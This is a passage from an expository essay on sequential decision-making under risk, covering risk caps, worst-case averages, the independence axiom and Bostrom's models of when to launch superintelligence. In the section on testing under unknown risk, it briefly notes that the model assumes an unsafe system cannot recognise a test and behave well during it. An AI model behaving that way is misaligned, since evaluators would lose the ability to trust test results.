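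Haviv's remedy was to require the limit to hold on every path the process may take, instead of on average. A plan that meets this requirement at the start also meets it at every later point. In his example, however, no plan meets it, because half the time chance leads to the states with a 20% share and nobody can prevent it. Chong and colleagues therefore suggest limiting only what the decision maker can influence. If each option at y has a separate limit of 12.5%, option b is best from both x and y. This restores consistency by giving up the original limit on the total, since the expected share from the start is then 15%.

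### The same limit at every step

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a rover in a cave to show how badly a limit that applies only at the start can work. The rover must drive through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, which would damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The expected cost must not exceed 5, and the rover has a sensor that is right 80% of the time.

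The expected cost of entering tunnel A is 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it reports none. The two reports are equally likely, so always entering tunnel A has an expected cost of exactly 5. This also has the highest reward, so under the best plan the rover enters tunnel A even after a report of rocks, although a safe tunnel is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

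A rover that planned again after the report, with a fresh limit of 5, would switch to tunnel B. In the simplified version of the problem, a rover that will change its plan this way would have done better to choose tunnel B at the start.

Ho and colleagues also impose the limit at every later point. Whatever has happened so far, the cost already incurred plus the expected cost still to come must stay within the original limit. They prove that Bellman's principle then holds and that some best plan makes no random choices. However, the rule can reduce gains. In the tree with A and B, the risky option at B carries a 2% risk, so the rule forbids it and the developer gains 0 instead of 25.

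Even in the release example, the two kinds of cap can give different results. Testing first and releasing only after a pass has a total risk of 0.2%. After a pass, though, the chance that the model is flawed is 0.226%, because a pass rules out the cases in which a flag would have prevented the release. A cap of 0.21% on the whole plan therefore permits this plan, but the same cap at every decision node prevents the developer from releasing any model.

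*Distinguish or Homogenize* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in tests of planners that try to recover from trouble while their resources permanently run out. Some cautious planners stayed within the failure limit but seldom succeeded. Two others did better on some tests but reached failure levels of 0.25 to 0.40 on others, because they used up their remaining margin on diagnosis. The paper's own planner checks after each relevant change whether a safe way to continue still exists. Several other planners succeeded more often than it did on some tests, but only by exceeding the failure limit.

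A still more local rule limits the risk of each action. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule to software agents that rely on stored information, such as a shipping address recorded two months ago. The agent acts only if the expected loss from the action is low enough and the probability of serious harm is below a set limit. Otherwise it checks the information or declines to act. That address may be reliable enough for a parcel of printed documents but too uncertain for a valuable item.

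In one test environment, the method approved no harmful actions by the paper's measure and spent about a third less on checks than a fixed rule with the same information. But limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk, because small risks accumulate over many actions.

### Averages over the worst cases

A cap on the probability of disaster doesn't account for how bad the disaster is. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does, because it is the average result over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. It is a standard risk measure in banking regulation and seems well suited to decisions in which disasters matter more than ordinary outcomes.

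The option this measure ranks best can also change partway through a tree. Suppose trouble arises with probability 5%, and the decision maker must then choose between a sure loss of 50 and a 20% chance of losing 100. If no trouble arises, nothing is lost.

| Choice if trouble arises | Average of worst 10%, judged at that node | Average of worst 10%, judged from the start | Expected loss from the start |
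|---|---|---|---|
| Sure loss of 50 | 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 20% chance of losing 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

At the node, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes are all losses of 100, so the sure loss of 50 looks better. From the start, the gamble has only a 1% chance of losing 100, so the worst 10% of all cases consists of that 1% and another 9% with no loss, for an average loss of 10. With the sure loss, the worst 10% consists of 5% of cases with a loss of 50 and 5% with no loss, for an average loss of 25. An analyst who applies the measure at the node therefore rejects the gamble, even though the best plan judged from the start includes it.

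The choice reverses because the tail includes different cases at each point. Seen from the start, the whole branch with the trouble fits inside the worst 10%, so all its outcomes count and the gamble is better because its average loss is lower. If the decision maker looked at less than the worst 2% of cases, such as the worst 1%, the sure loss would be better from the start too.

In the release example, a developer who judged each option by the average of its worst 10% of cases would never test. They would release at once if the loss were below 400 and hold if it were higher. With a loss of 10,000, testing first and releasing after a pass scores about −205, while holding scores 0. Testing would score below zero even if the loss were small. The test flags 11.6% of models, so in every case in the worst 10%, the developer paid for the test and either held the model or released a flawed one.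 The measure therefore leaves out all the sound models that the test allows the developer to release. At a loss of 10,000, the test becomes worthwhile only if the developer averages over at least the worst 33.5% of cases.

### Decision trees for extreme events

Engineers faced these difficulties while planning for floods and other disasters. Haimes (1992), in *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value*, argues that an expected value combines catastrophes with minor events and so understates what managers worry about most. This criticism is fair for averages of money or damaged buildings, but it applies less to expected utility, because the decision maker can assign a catastrophe a far lower utility than its monetary cost suggests.

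Haimes, Li and Tulsiani (1990), in *Multiobjective Decision‐Tree Analysis*, extended decision trees to handle several objectives at once. In their example, a flood-warning system, they scored lives lost and property lost separately. For each, they considered both the ordinary expected value and the expected value in extreme cases. They found theoretical difficulties in computing the extreme-case value stage by stage, and made simplifying assumptions to keep the calculation manageable.

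They also found that decisions about gathering evidence affect the list of surviving options in a way that doesn't occur with a single score. The release example partly illustrates this. With one score, a test is worth running only if it raises the value of the best plan. When value and risk are scored separately, testing adds a plan worth 83.2 at a 0.2% risk, which falls between releasing at once and holding, and both of those plans stay on the list.

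The obstacle to folding back is easiest to see for losses above a fixed threshold. Their conditional average is a ratio:

(expected loss from cases above the threshold) / (probability of a case above the threshold).

The average loss, given that the loss exceeds a threshold, can rank two options differently at a decision node and at the start of the tree. This average is a ratio, and the ratio for the whole tree is not the average of its branches' ratios weighted by the branches' probabilities. Suppose the threshold is 20 and a decision node, reached with probability 5%, offers a choice between a sure loss of 50 and a 20% chance of losing 100. Another branch, with probability 10%, always brings a loss of 25, and the rest of the tree brings no loss. At the decision node, the conditional averages are 50 for the sure loss and 100 for the gamble, so the sure loss looks better. From the start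 of the tree, they are 33.3 and 31.8, so the gamble looks better.

Frohwein and Lambert (2000), in *Risk of Extreme Events in Multiobjective Decision Trees Part 1. Severe Events*, avoid this problem by splitting the measure, which is a ratio, into its numerator and denominator. Both are ordinary averages, so the analyst can fold them back through the tree as separate scores and divide at the end, without evaluating every plan. The paper applies the method to a highway expansion.

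Frohwein and Lambert optimise the conditional average along with other aims, including the ordinary expected value. This is wise, because the conditional average can improve when a plan gets worse. For example, a plan with a 1% chance of losing 100 has a conditional average loss of 100 above a threshold of 50. Adding a 9% chance of losing 60 makes the plan worse but lowers that average to 64.

The problem is harder when the share of cases is fixed instead of the threshold, as in the worst-10% example, because the threshold then depends on the whole plan. *Risk of Extreme Events in Multiobjective Decision Trees Part 2. Rare Events* (Frohwein, Haimes and Lambert, 2000) uses an approximation from the statistics of extremes that again splits into two parts. This makes the tree manageable, but the quality of the resulting plan depends on the accuracy of the approximation.

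### A popular shortcut that fails

Computer scientists later adopted what looked like an exact method for the worst-share average. It tracks a risk level at each node, which is the share of that node's outcomes that belong to the overall worst cases. In the example with the sure loss of 50, the risk level is 10% at the start and 100% at the node where trouble arises. An analyst who knew the right level at each node could apply the measure there and get an answer that agreed with the one from the start. Yinlam Chow and co-authors used this idea to build a version of folding back in a 2015 paper, and many others followed it, including work on steering automated vehicles.

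*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that the method can choose the wrong plan, however finely the program divides the risk levels. In the paper's counterexample, the aim is to maximize the average of the worst half of outcomes. Chance leads to one of two states with equal probability. In the first, the decision maker can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble with a 40% chance of losing 50 and a 60% chance of gaining 100. The second always gives 10.

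A plan that takes the certain 0 scores 0, because the worst half of its outcomes all give 0. If the plan takes the gamble instead, the worst half consists of the 20% of cases that lose 50 and another 30% that give 10, so the score is −14. The best possible score is therefore 0, but the method gives 4.

For a fixed plan, the method gives the correct score, as Hau and colleagues confirm. An imagined opponent chooses how much of the worst half of outcomes comes from each state to make the average as low as possible, and that lowest average is the plan's true score. To find the best plan, though, the method reverses the order, so the opponent chooses the split first and the decision maker then picks the better action for it. If 60% of the worst half comes from the first state, both actions score 4, and every other split lets the decision maker score more. A real decision maker has to commit to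 one action first, and that choice determines the worst half of the outcomes.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the error to contradictory risk levels. In the version of the counterexample they examined, the method's plan takes the cautious action in the first state if the risk level there is 50% or less, and a bolder one if it is higher. The method assigns that state a level of 50%, so the plan takes the cautious action. But then the worst half of outcomes comes entirely from the first state, so the correct level there is 100%, and at that level the plan takes the bolder action. No level is consistent with both the plan and its results, so the method's score is too high.

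Godbout and Durand also show that correcting the code would not solve this problem. The method was appealing partly because a single table, with one action for each node and risk level, would serve decision makers with any attitude to risk. In their example, three people who care about the worst 25%, 50% and 75% of outcomes all reach the same node with a risk level of 50%, but each needs a different action, so no single table can serve all three. They advise training a separate plan for each attitude to risk.

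### Methods that do work

There is a correct way to use folding back for the worst-share average, and it needs only one extra number. For a share α, the average loss in the worst cases equals

the minimum, over all thresholds z, of z + (expected loss in excess of z) / α.

For any fixed z, this is the expected value of a number assigned to each final outcome, so the analyst can fold back the tree as usual. The analyst repeats this for different values of z, and the plan with the lowest result is the best. In the example with the sure loss of 50, a threshold of 0 gives 25 for the sure loss and 10 for the gamble. A threshold of 50 gives 50 for the sure loss and 55 for the gamble. The lowest figure is 10, so the analyst chooses the gamble, which agrees with the comparison from the start.

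If gains and losses build up along the way, the running total has to be part of the state. Hau and colleagues stress that their counterexample doesn't affect methods that track this total. Many researchers had avoided those methods because the total can take any value, while a risk level always lies between 0 and 1 and so is easier to handle computationally.

Another measure, value at risk, gives the boundary of the worst cases rather than their average. Hau and colleagues prove that tracking risk levels does work for this measure, because finding the best split and finding the best action are both maximisations and can be done in either order. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) solves the same kind of problem by adding a target to the state. The program subtracts each reward from the target and works backwards to find the plan with the lowest chance of missing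 the target.

But value at risk is a poor guide to catastrophes. In the release example, with a share of 10%, releasing at once has a value at risk of 100, which is the gain from a sound model. That figure is the same whether a flawed release loses 200 or 10,000, because the 2% chance of a flaw lies entirely beyond the 10% boundary.

An analyst can also solve the whole tree at once instead of folding it back. *Decision Programming for Mixed-Integer Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) turns the tree into a single optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each possible choice. The analyst can then add a constraint that caps the probability of disaster or limits conditional value at risk, and can also find every plan that no other plan beats on all scores. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026) offers another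 formulation of such problems. It also mentions the simpler option of building the attitude to risk into the utility of each path, so that maximising expected utility is enough.

### Measuring risk at each stage

Some analysts prefer to change the measure so that folding back works without extra scores. They compute the average of the worst 10% of outcomes at the final chance node, treat the result as certain, and apply the same measure again one stage earlier. Each node's number then depends only on what follows it. A plan that is best at the start remains best at every later node it reaches, so the measure is time consistent.

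In the example with the sure loss of 50, the gamble scores 100 at the node and the sure loss scores 50. Carried back to the start, these scores become 50 and 25. The analyst chooses the sure loss at both points and has no reason to change the plan later. But the gamble's score of 50 at the start is no longer the average of its worst 10% of outcomes, which is 10. It is closer to an average of the worst outcomes within that worst group. Over three stages, the measure can end up averaging only the worst 0.1% of outcomes.

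The score then depends on how the analyst divides the decision into stages. A 1% chance of losing 100 scores 10 if the tree shows it as a single step. If the tree instead shows a 5% chance of trouble, followed by a 20% chance that the trouble causes the loss, the same 1% chance scores 50. Adding an intermediate report to the tree can therefore make a plan look five times worse, even if nobody can act on the report.

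## Preferences and beliefs for which folding back fails

Risk caps and worst-case averages conflict with folding back for the same reason: both violate the independence axiom. Under this axiom, a preference between two options should not change when someone mixes each with the same third possibility. If a person prefers A to B, then for any option C and any probability p above zero, they should also prefer

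p × A + (1 − p) × C to p × B + (1 − p) × C,

where the first expression means a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

The usual argument for the independence axiom is that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a lottery between A and C to the same lottery with B in place of A. If the lottery gives C, the choice between A and B made no difference. If it doesn't, the person gets A or B, and they prefer A. A 1% cap on the risk of ruin violates the axiom because a developer must refuse an option with a 2% chance of ruin, but may accept a coin toss between that option and a safe one, since the overall chance of ruin is then 1%.

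A decision node that comes after a chance node is part of a probability mixture. Someone who violates the independence axiom may therefore rank the options differently at the node than at the start of the tree. This cannot happen under expected utility, so pruning is safe there.

### Allais's choices as a tree

In Allais's 1953 example, people make two choices. The first is between 1 million for certain and a lottery that gives 5 million with probability 10%, 1 million with probability 89% and nothing with probability 1%. The second is between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first and the 10% chance of 5 million in the second.

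No utilities can justify both choices. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first choice means that 0.11 × u(1 million) is more than 0.10 × u(5 million), and the second means that it is less.

The second case can also be drawn as a two-stage tree. Chance first gives nothing with probability 89%. Otherwise, the person chooses between a sure 1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of 5 million. At the start, the person is comparing an 11% chance of 1 million with a 10% chance of 5 million, so they plan to gamble. If they get past the first stage, the million is certain, and many people would now take it, abandoning the plan they first judged best. An analyst who folds back the tree also rejects that plan, because they eliminate the gamble at the choice node before taking the 89% chance into account.

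Anyone who makes both of Allais's choices will reverse a plan in one tree or the other. A person who would still gamble at the later node avoids a reversal when the 89% branch gives nothing. But when that branch gives 1 million, the same person plans to take the sure sum and then gambles on reaching the node.

### Extra weight for the worst case

The main philosophical defence of such choices is risk-weighted expected utility, which Lara Buchak set out in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. The analyst ranks the possible utilities from the worst, u₁, upwards. The value of an option is then

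u₁ + r(q₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(q₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …,

where q₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, q₃ the probability of getting at least u₃, and so on. The function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(q) = q, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. For a cautious person r(q) is lower than q, so the chance of doing better than the worst case counts for less.

Suppose, for illustration, that r divides the odds by ten. A 10-in-11 chance has odds of 10 to 1, which become even odds, so its weight is ½. If 1 million has utility 100 and 5 million has utility 150, Allais's tree gives these scores:

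| Option at the later node | Score at the start | Score at the node |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 1 million | 1.22 | 100 |
| 10-in-11 chance of 5 million | 1.65 | 75 |

The theory appeals to people who fear catastrophe because it separates how bad a disaster is from how much its possibility should count, which expected utility combines. A developer could agree that a failure is worth −200 and still feel that, in a decision that can't be repeated, a 2% chance of it should get more than 2% of the weight. If the odds against failure are divided by ten, the 2% chance gets a weight of about 17%. In a straight choice between releasing and holding, the developer would then release only if the loss were below 490, compared with 4,900 under expected utility.

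However, a developer who keeps to expected utility and multiplies the loss by ten gets the same limit. In a single choice with two possible results, giving a disaster more weight has the same effect as valuing it as worse. The developer who changes the valuation can still fold back the tree. The two approaches have different effects only when there are more than two possible results, as there are once the developer considers a test.

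### What folding back requires

LaValle and Wapman (1986), in *Rolling Back Decision Trees Requires the Independence Axiom!*, linked folding back to the independence axiom. As Sarin and Wakker describe the result, it assumes that folding back a tree agrees with evaluating an equivalent tree in which the person chooses a whole plan at the start. It also assumes that people treat a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery, with the probabilities multiplied together. Allais's tree shows why independence follows. The analyst compares A with B at the node, and compares the same two options, each mixed with C, at the start. The answers agree on every tree only if mixing never changes the preference.

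Sarin and Wakker get to independence from less. They don't need numerical probabilities or a rule for multiplying them. Their requirements are these:

- The person can rank all options consistently, always prefers a higher payoff, and does not change their evaluation abruptly when a payoff changes slightly. Payoffs can be any real numbers.
- The person folds back the tree, so each node's value is independent of other branches.
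- Swapping or merging two consecutive chance nodes, with no decision between them, leaves the ranking of options unchanged.

In one example, an ice-cream seller's profit depends on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. If the weather comes first in the tree, folding back lets the seller judge the two warm-weather profits together, without looking at the cold-weather ones. If the crowd comes first, the seller can likewise judge the two big-crowd profits without looking at the small-crowd ones. A 1968 theorem by W. M. Gorman then implies that the seller can judge each of the four combinations separately from the rest. This is the sure-thing principle, Savage's form of the independence axiom.

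The swap is essential to the proof. Many theories that depart from expected utility allow folding back if the order of the chance nodes is fixed, but the answer depends on that order. Suppose the seller earns 100 from ice cream on a warm day with a big crowd, nothing on a warm day with a small one, and 50 from coffee on any cold day. Warm weather and a big crowd are independent, and each has a probability of one half. With the odds divided by ten, folding back gives this day of trading a value of 12.8 if the weather comes first and 9.1 if the crowd does. Applying the formula once to the whole list of results gives the same day a value of 13.2.

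Sarin and Wakker accept that order may influence people in psychology experiments, but in decision analysis they regard it as an arbitrary choice by whoever draws the tree. Independence alone is slightly weaker than expected utility, because it allows the value of a payoff to depend on the event that produces it. But expected utility follows if probabilities are available and the person accepts the swap for all events.

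Hazen (1987), in *Does Rolling Back Decision Trees Really Require the Independence Axiom?*, replied to LaValle and Wapman that most folding back is proper without independence. In his view, the illegitimate step is turning the tree into a list of whole plans. This defends folding back, but anyone who accepts it can no longer show that the answer is the best available by comparing it with every plan on the list.

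### What to do about a plan one will want to abandon

In a staged decision, a person whose preferences violate independence can choose afresh at each node, predict their later choices and plan around them, or stick to the original plan.

The release example shows how these differ. Suppose the loss is 3,000, the test is free, and the developer divides the odds by ten. At the start, testing and releasing only after a pass scores −16, so holding, at 0, is better. But if the model passes, releasing it scores 31. The assessment changes because the test flags some sound models. At the start, the chance of gaining 100 is only 88.2%, which r reduces to a weight of 43%. After a pass, the chance is 99.8% and its weight is 98%. The weight on the disaster is about 2% both times.

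A developer who chooses afresh might accept the free test intending to hold the release regardless of the result, but then release after a pass. The argument for releasing is that a flag can no longer happen, so it should not affect the choice. Peter Hammond (1988) based his defence of expected utility on this idea that only the consequences still available should count. But he also required people to choose at each node what they had planned to choose there, and showed that the two requirements together imply independence and a complete ranking of options. A developer who meets only the first requirement carries out a plan they had scored below doing nothing. A trader can exploit this by selling them a commitment at the start and its cancellation later, much as with the developer who ignored small probabilities.

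A developer who predicts their own choices avoids that trap. They foresee that they would release after a pass, so they value the test branch at −16 and hold at once. This is ordinary folding back, which treats the later choice as settled. But the developer now turns down free evidence about safety, and would accept a loss of up to 16 to avoid it. Under expected utility, free evidence can never make a decision worse. In Allais's tree, the same foresight leaves the person with a plan that scores 1.22, even though one scoring 1.65 is available, unless they can bind themselves in advance.

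Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, argues that giving up independence leads to incoherence in staged decisions even for people with this foresight. The incoherence arises when someone replaces a later option with one they consider equally good. At Allais's node, the gamble scores 75, the same as a sure sum of utility 75. At the start, the gamble scores 1.65 and that sure sum only 0.92. The person is indifferent between the two at the only point where they will choose between them, yet replacing the gamble with the sure sum nearly halves the value of the plan. Seidenfeld would rather give up the requirement that a person can always rank their options.

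Edward McClennen (1990) used the term resolute choice for sticking to the plan that was best at the start. A resolute developer can accept the free test and hold the model whatever the result, and a resolute person in Allais's tree gambles as intended. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) defends the related view that risks a person has already run may properly affect what they want afterwards. Its example is a mother with one treat and two children, who prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. After the toss, the losing child points out that the mother still prefers a toss to a sure gift and asks for another. The mother can reasonably refuse, because that child has already had a chance.

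The example is more persuasive about fairness than about the developer. If the model passes the test, the resolute developer has to withhold it despite now preferring to release it, only because the test might have flagged it. Sarin and Wakker also point out a practical problem. If the value at one node depends on what might have happened elsewhere, the analyst can no longer fold back the tree in the usual way and has to compare whole plans.

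Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, disputes the argument that preferences violating independence are irrational because people who hold them end up badly off by their own standards. She argues that if their attitude to risk is part of what they ultimately care about, the choices that look self-defeating may serve their ends. If the attitude only serves other ends, they can avoid the damaging choices without adopting expected utility. This reply concerns the person's own interests, but in the release example, a developer who refuses a free safety test also harms other people.

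### When the developer knows only a range

So far, the developer has put the chance of a flaw, p, at exactly 2%. Suppose instead that the evidence supports only a range from 1% to 10%. With a loss of 10,000 and the usual test cost, testing and releasing only after a pass is worth 85 − 1,090p.

| Plan | Value at p = 1% | Value at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | −1 | −910 |
| Hold at once | 0 | 0 |
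| Test, release only after a pass | 74.1 | −24 |

A developer can judge each plan by the worst probability in the range, a rule called Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin). Holding then ranks higher, because 0 is more than −24. This rule always produces a ranking, but critics find it too conservative because it uses only the worst probability.

Alternatively, the developer can keep every plan that is best for at least one probability in the range. Isaac Levi, who proposed this rule, called such plans E-admissible. Testing is best below about 7.8% and holding is best above it, so the developer keeps both and rejects releasing at once, which is never best. The rule does not decide between the remaining two plans. Seidenfeld preferred this incompleteness to a failure of independence. If the range were 1% to 5%, testing would be the only choice under either rule.

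Huntley and Troffaes (2011) adapted folding back to rules like these in *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*. Since a node may no longer have a single best value, the analyst keeps all the acceptable sub-plans there and combines them at earlier nodes, applying the rule again each time. This method gives the same result as comparing all whole plans on every tree if and only if the rule satisfies the four conditions from their general theorem.

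E-admissibility satisfies these conditions if every possible state of the world has a positive probability throughout the range. So does maximality, a slightly more permissive rule that rejects an option only if a single alternative is better for every probability in the range. Neither rule is guaranteed to satisfy the conditions if the lowest probability of reaching some decision node is zero. Γ-maximin and interval dominance both violate the condition that a fixed result on another branch must not make a rejected option acceptable. Interval dominance rejects an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest.

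In the release example with a range from 1% to 10%, folding back by E-admissibility leaves holding as the only option after a flag. After a pass, it keeps both releasing and holding, because each is best for part of the range. At the first node, it eliminates testing and then holding whatever the result, because holding at once is always better by 5. That leaves the same two plans as before.

But the developer now has to remember which plan they chose. If they pay for the test and get a pass, holding is acceptable at that node considered alone, so they could choose it there. They would then have carried out the plan that is worse than holding at once in every possible case. Huntley and Troffaes observe that a whole-plan solution may be acceptable only if the person cannot change their mind, for example because they have instructed others to carry out the plan.

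Using ranges of probabilities also makes it less clear when a test is worth buying. In one example, a walker can buy a newspaper for its weather forecast before deciding whether to take a waterproof. With exact probabilities, the walker should buy it if it costs less than 1.2 units of utility. If the walker allows a 10% chance that these probabilities are completely wrong, buying is clearly right below 0.58 and clearly wrong above 1.58. Between those prices, maximality permits either choice.

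### Two ways the answers come apart

Huntley and Troffaes give a small example in which interval dominance fails. It uses a fair coin and an independent event E, whose probability lies between 25% and 75%. After tails, the person receives 4 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected payoff is between 1 and 3. After heads, the person chooses between X, which always pays 1, and Y, which pays 3.5 if E happens and 1.5 if it doesn't.

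At that node, Y is worth between 2 and 3. Its lowest value is above the 1 from X, so folding back discards X. At the start of the tree, the plan with Y is worth between 1.5 and 3, and the plan with X is worth between 1 and 2. These ranges overlap, so comparing whole plans keeps both.

Here folding back gives the more sensible answer. Y has a higher payoff than X whatever happens, so nobody should want the plan with X. The ranges overlap only because interval dominance compares X's plan when E is likely with Y's plan when E is unlikely. Maximality compares them at the same probability and rejects X at both points. Interval dominance is still useful as a quick first filter, because folding back with it never discards a plan that maximality or E-admissibility would keep. The analyst can then apply either of those stricter rules to the remaining plans.

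Folding back can do more damage with Γ-maximin, because it may discard every plan that the rule itself ranks highest. In an example with the same coin and event, the choice after heads is between a sure 1.5 and an option that pays 4 if E does not happen and 0 if it does. At the node, that option may be worth only 1, so the person takes the sure 1.5. From the start, though, the option perfectly hedges the tails branch, so the plan that includes it is worth exactly 2 whatever the probability of E, while the plan with the sure 1.5 may be worth only 1.25.

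One remedy is to build the range stage by stage, letting the probability of E take any value from 25% to 75% after heads and, separately, any value in that range after tails. The hedge is then unreliable, because E might be likely after heads and unlikely after tails. The hedging plan has a worst value of 1, compared with 1.25 for the sure sum, so the person chooses the sure sum at both points. However, this consistency comes from ignoring the person's knowledge that the coin has no influence on E.

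Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a restriction of this kind in 2003. Hill (2013) gives a principled reason for it in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*. He argues that a person's plans need to agree with their later preferences only in the contingencies that the person envisages and plans for, and that a theorist may not choose those contingencies for them. If consistency is understood this way, he concludes, people can ignore branches that can no longer occur, keep to their plans and still depart from expected utility.

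## Models and real decisions about releasing AI systems

Most published models of when to launch advanced AI maximise an expected value, so backward induction is valid for them. They differ mainly in what they count as lost if the launch goes wrong. That choice determines the value assigned to the irreversible outcome, and depending on that value, the best plan can be anything from launching today to waiting most of a century.

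### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence, which here means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. His first model has two options, launching immediately and never launching. Without a launch, the average person has 40 years left. A successful launch brings medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everybody at once. If it fails with probability x, launching gives a longer expected life when

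(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97.1%.

We can put this on the scale of the release example by subtracting the 40 years from every outcome. Never launching is then worth 0, success gains 1,360 years and failure loses 40. If success is worth 100, the death of everyone alive is a loss of only 2.9. The loss is so small because the model counts only the years that people would otherwise have lived, and they would all have died within decades. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares the decision to that of a heart patient considering risky surgery.

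The price depends heavily on the other assumptions. The last row uses his formula for discounting future years.

| Assumption | Price of failure if success is worth 100 | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years after a successful launch | 2.9 | 97.1% |
| The same, with life twice as good | 1.4 | 98.6% |
| Only 60 years after a successful launch | 200 | 33.3% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 126 | 44% |

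Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, so he uses a utility function that gives later years slightly less weight. With that function, a person refuses the coin toss but accepts the same gamble at a 60% chance of winning. In the first model, this function lowers the acceptable risk only to about 93%. A person whose utility was the logarithm of remaining years would accept no risk of immediate death, just as Kelly's gambler accepts no risk of total ruin.

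### How long to wait

In the next model, the launch can happen at any time, and safety work steadily reduces the probability of failure, P. But 2.5% of people die each year before the launch.

Consider a short further delay. Per year of delay, each person still alive gains 1,400 × rP years from the lower risk, where r is the rate at which safety work reduces P, plus one year of ordinary life. They lose 1,400 × m₀ × (1 − P) years because they may die before the launch, where m₀ is the present death rate of 2.5%. With m₁ for the death rate of 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch, the two sides balance when

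P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The best plan is to wait until the risk falls to this level and then launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the level is 18.6%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is at or below | Delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
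| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

The corresponding table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14.3 years, apparently repeating the entry for a starting risk of 80%, but the paper's formula gives 31.4.

Fast progress in safety work shortens the delay before launch because the work is soon done, but slow progress can also shorten it because people would die waiting for little improvement. If safety work achieves nothing, launching at once is optimal in the model even at a 95% risk of killing everyone. The arithmetic is correct for a value of 2.9, but it means that evidence that safety research is failing becomes a reason to launch sooner.

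Bostrom expects researchers to learn most once they have the finished system, so he assumes some weeks or months of very rapid progress at that point, about a year of fast progress, and slower progress afterwards. On these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years between building the system and deploying it. Sometimes it is also best to speed up development beforehand, to reach the period of rapid progress sooner. Both results depend on the assumed burst of progress, for which there can be no direct evidence until such a system exists.

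### When the risk is unknown

So far, the planner knows the starting risk. In a later version, the planner knows only that it is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, for an average of 50%. The system is tested each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a risk of P fails the test with probability P.

By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers it to about 24% and a fail raises it to about 64%. The test is much weaker than the one in the release example, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times in five. It can identify terrible systems but can hardly tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

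In the solution, the launch date depends on the test results. The planner launches early if the system keeps passing and continues the safety work if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that testing raises expected utility, sometimes by bringing the launch forward and sometimes by reducing the risk at launch. He adds that testing helps only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision. The calculation also assumes that an unsafe system cannot recognise the test and behave well during it.

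### Counting people who are not yet born

All these results are based only on the interests of people alive now. Bostrom says so and leaves future generations to later work. He also mentions his 2003 paper, in which he argued that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they reduced the risk of extinction.

Including future generations requires no new method, only different values at the final outcomes. Suppose that humanity's future after the present generation is worth F life-years for each person now alive. If the population stays at its present size, F is roughly the number of years that humanity survives. Extinction destroys F as well as the 40 years, so an immediate launch is better than none only if

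x < 1,360 / (1,400 + F).

The delays below are for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| F | Price of failure if success is worth 100 | Highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 97.1% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 1,400 | 106 | 48.6% | 17 years | 8.3% |
| 136,000 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 67 years | 0.04% |

A future of 136,000 years at today's population gives the release example's loss of 10,000. It also lengthens the delay from less than ten years to more than most people alive today would survive. If safety work makes no progress, a planner with this value of F never launches at a 50% risk, whereas Bostrom's planner launches at once.

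These figures assume that humanity's future is equally secure without a launch. The acceptable risk is higher if superintelligence would prevent other disasters, because never launching would then also put F at risk.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects strongly to leaving out future generations and doubts that most people care only about their own well-being. He also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Assigning a lower utility to extinction answers the objection about future generations but not the demand for consent, because backward induction assumes that somebody has the right to choose at each decision node, and the utilities at the ends of the branches cannot establish that right.

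Even people alive now have different interests in when to launch. With a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the formula gives a delay of about four months for someone with 10 years left and almost 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch. A population average therefore hides a conflict over who bears the risk of an early launch and who dies before a later one.

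### Whether the delay ever ends

Suppose the model recommends a delay of several years. When the planner runs it again a year later, the people then alive, including newborns, still have 40 years left on average. The model might therefore recommend the same delay again, and this could repeat forever.

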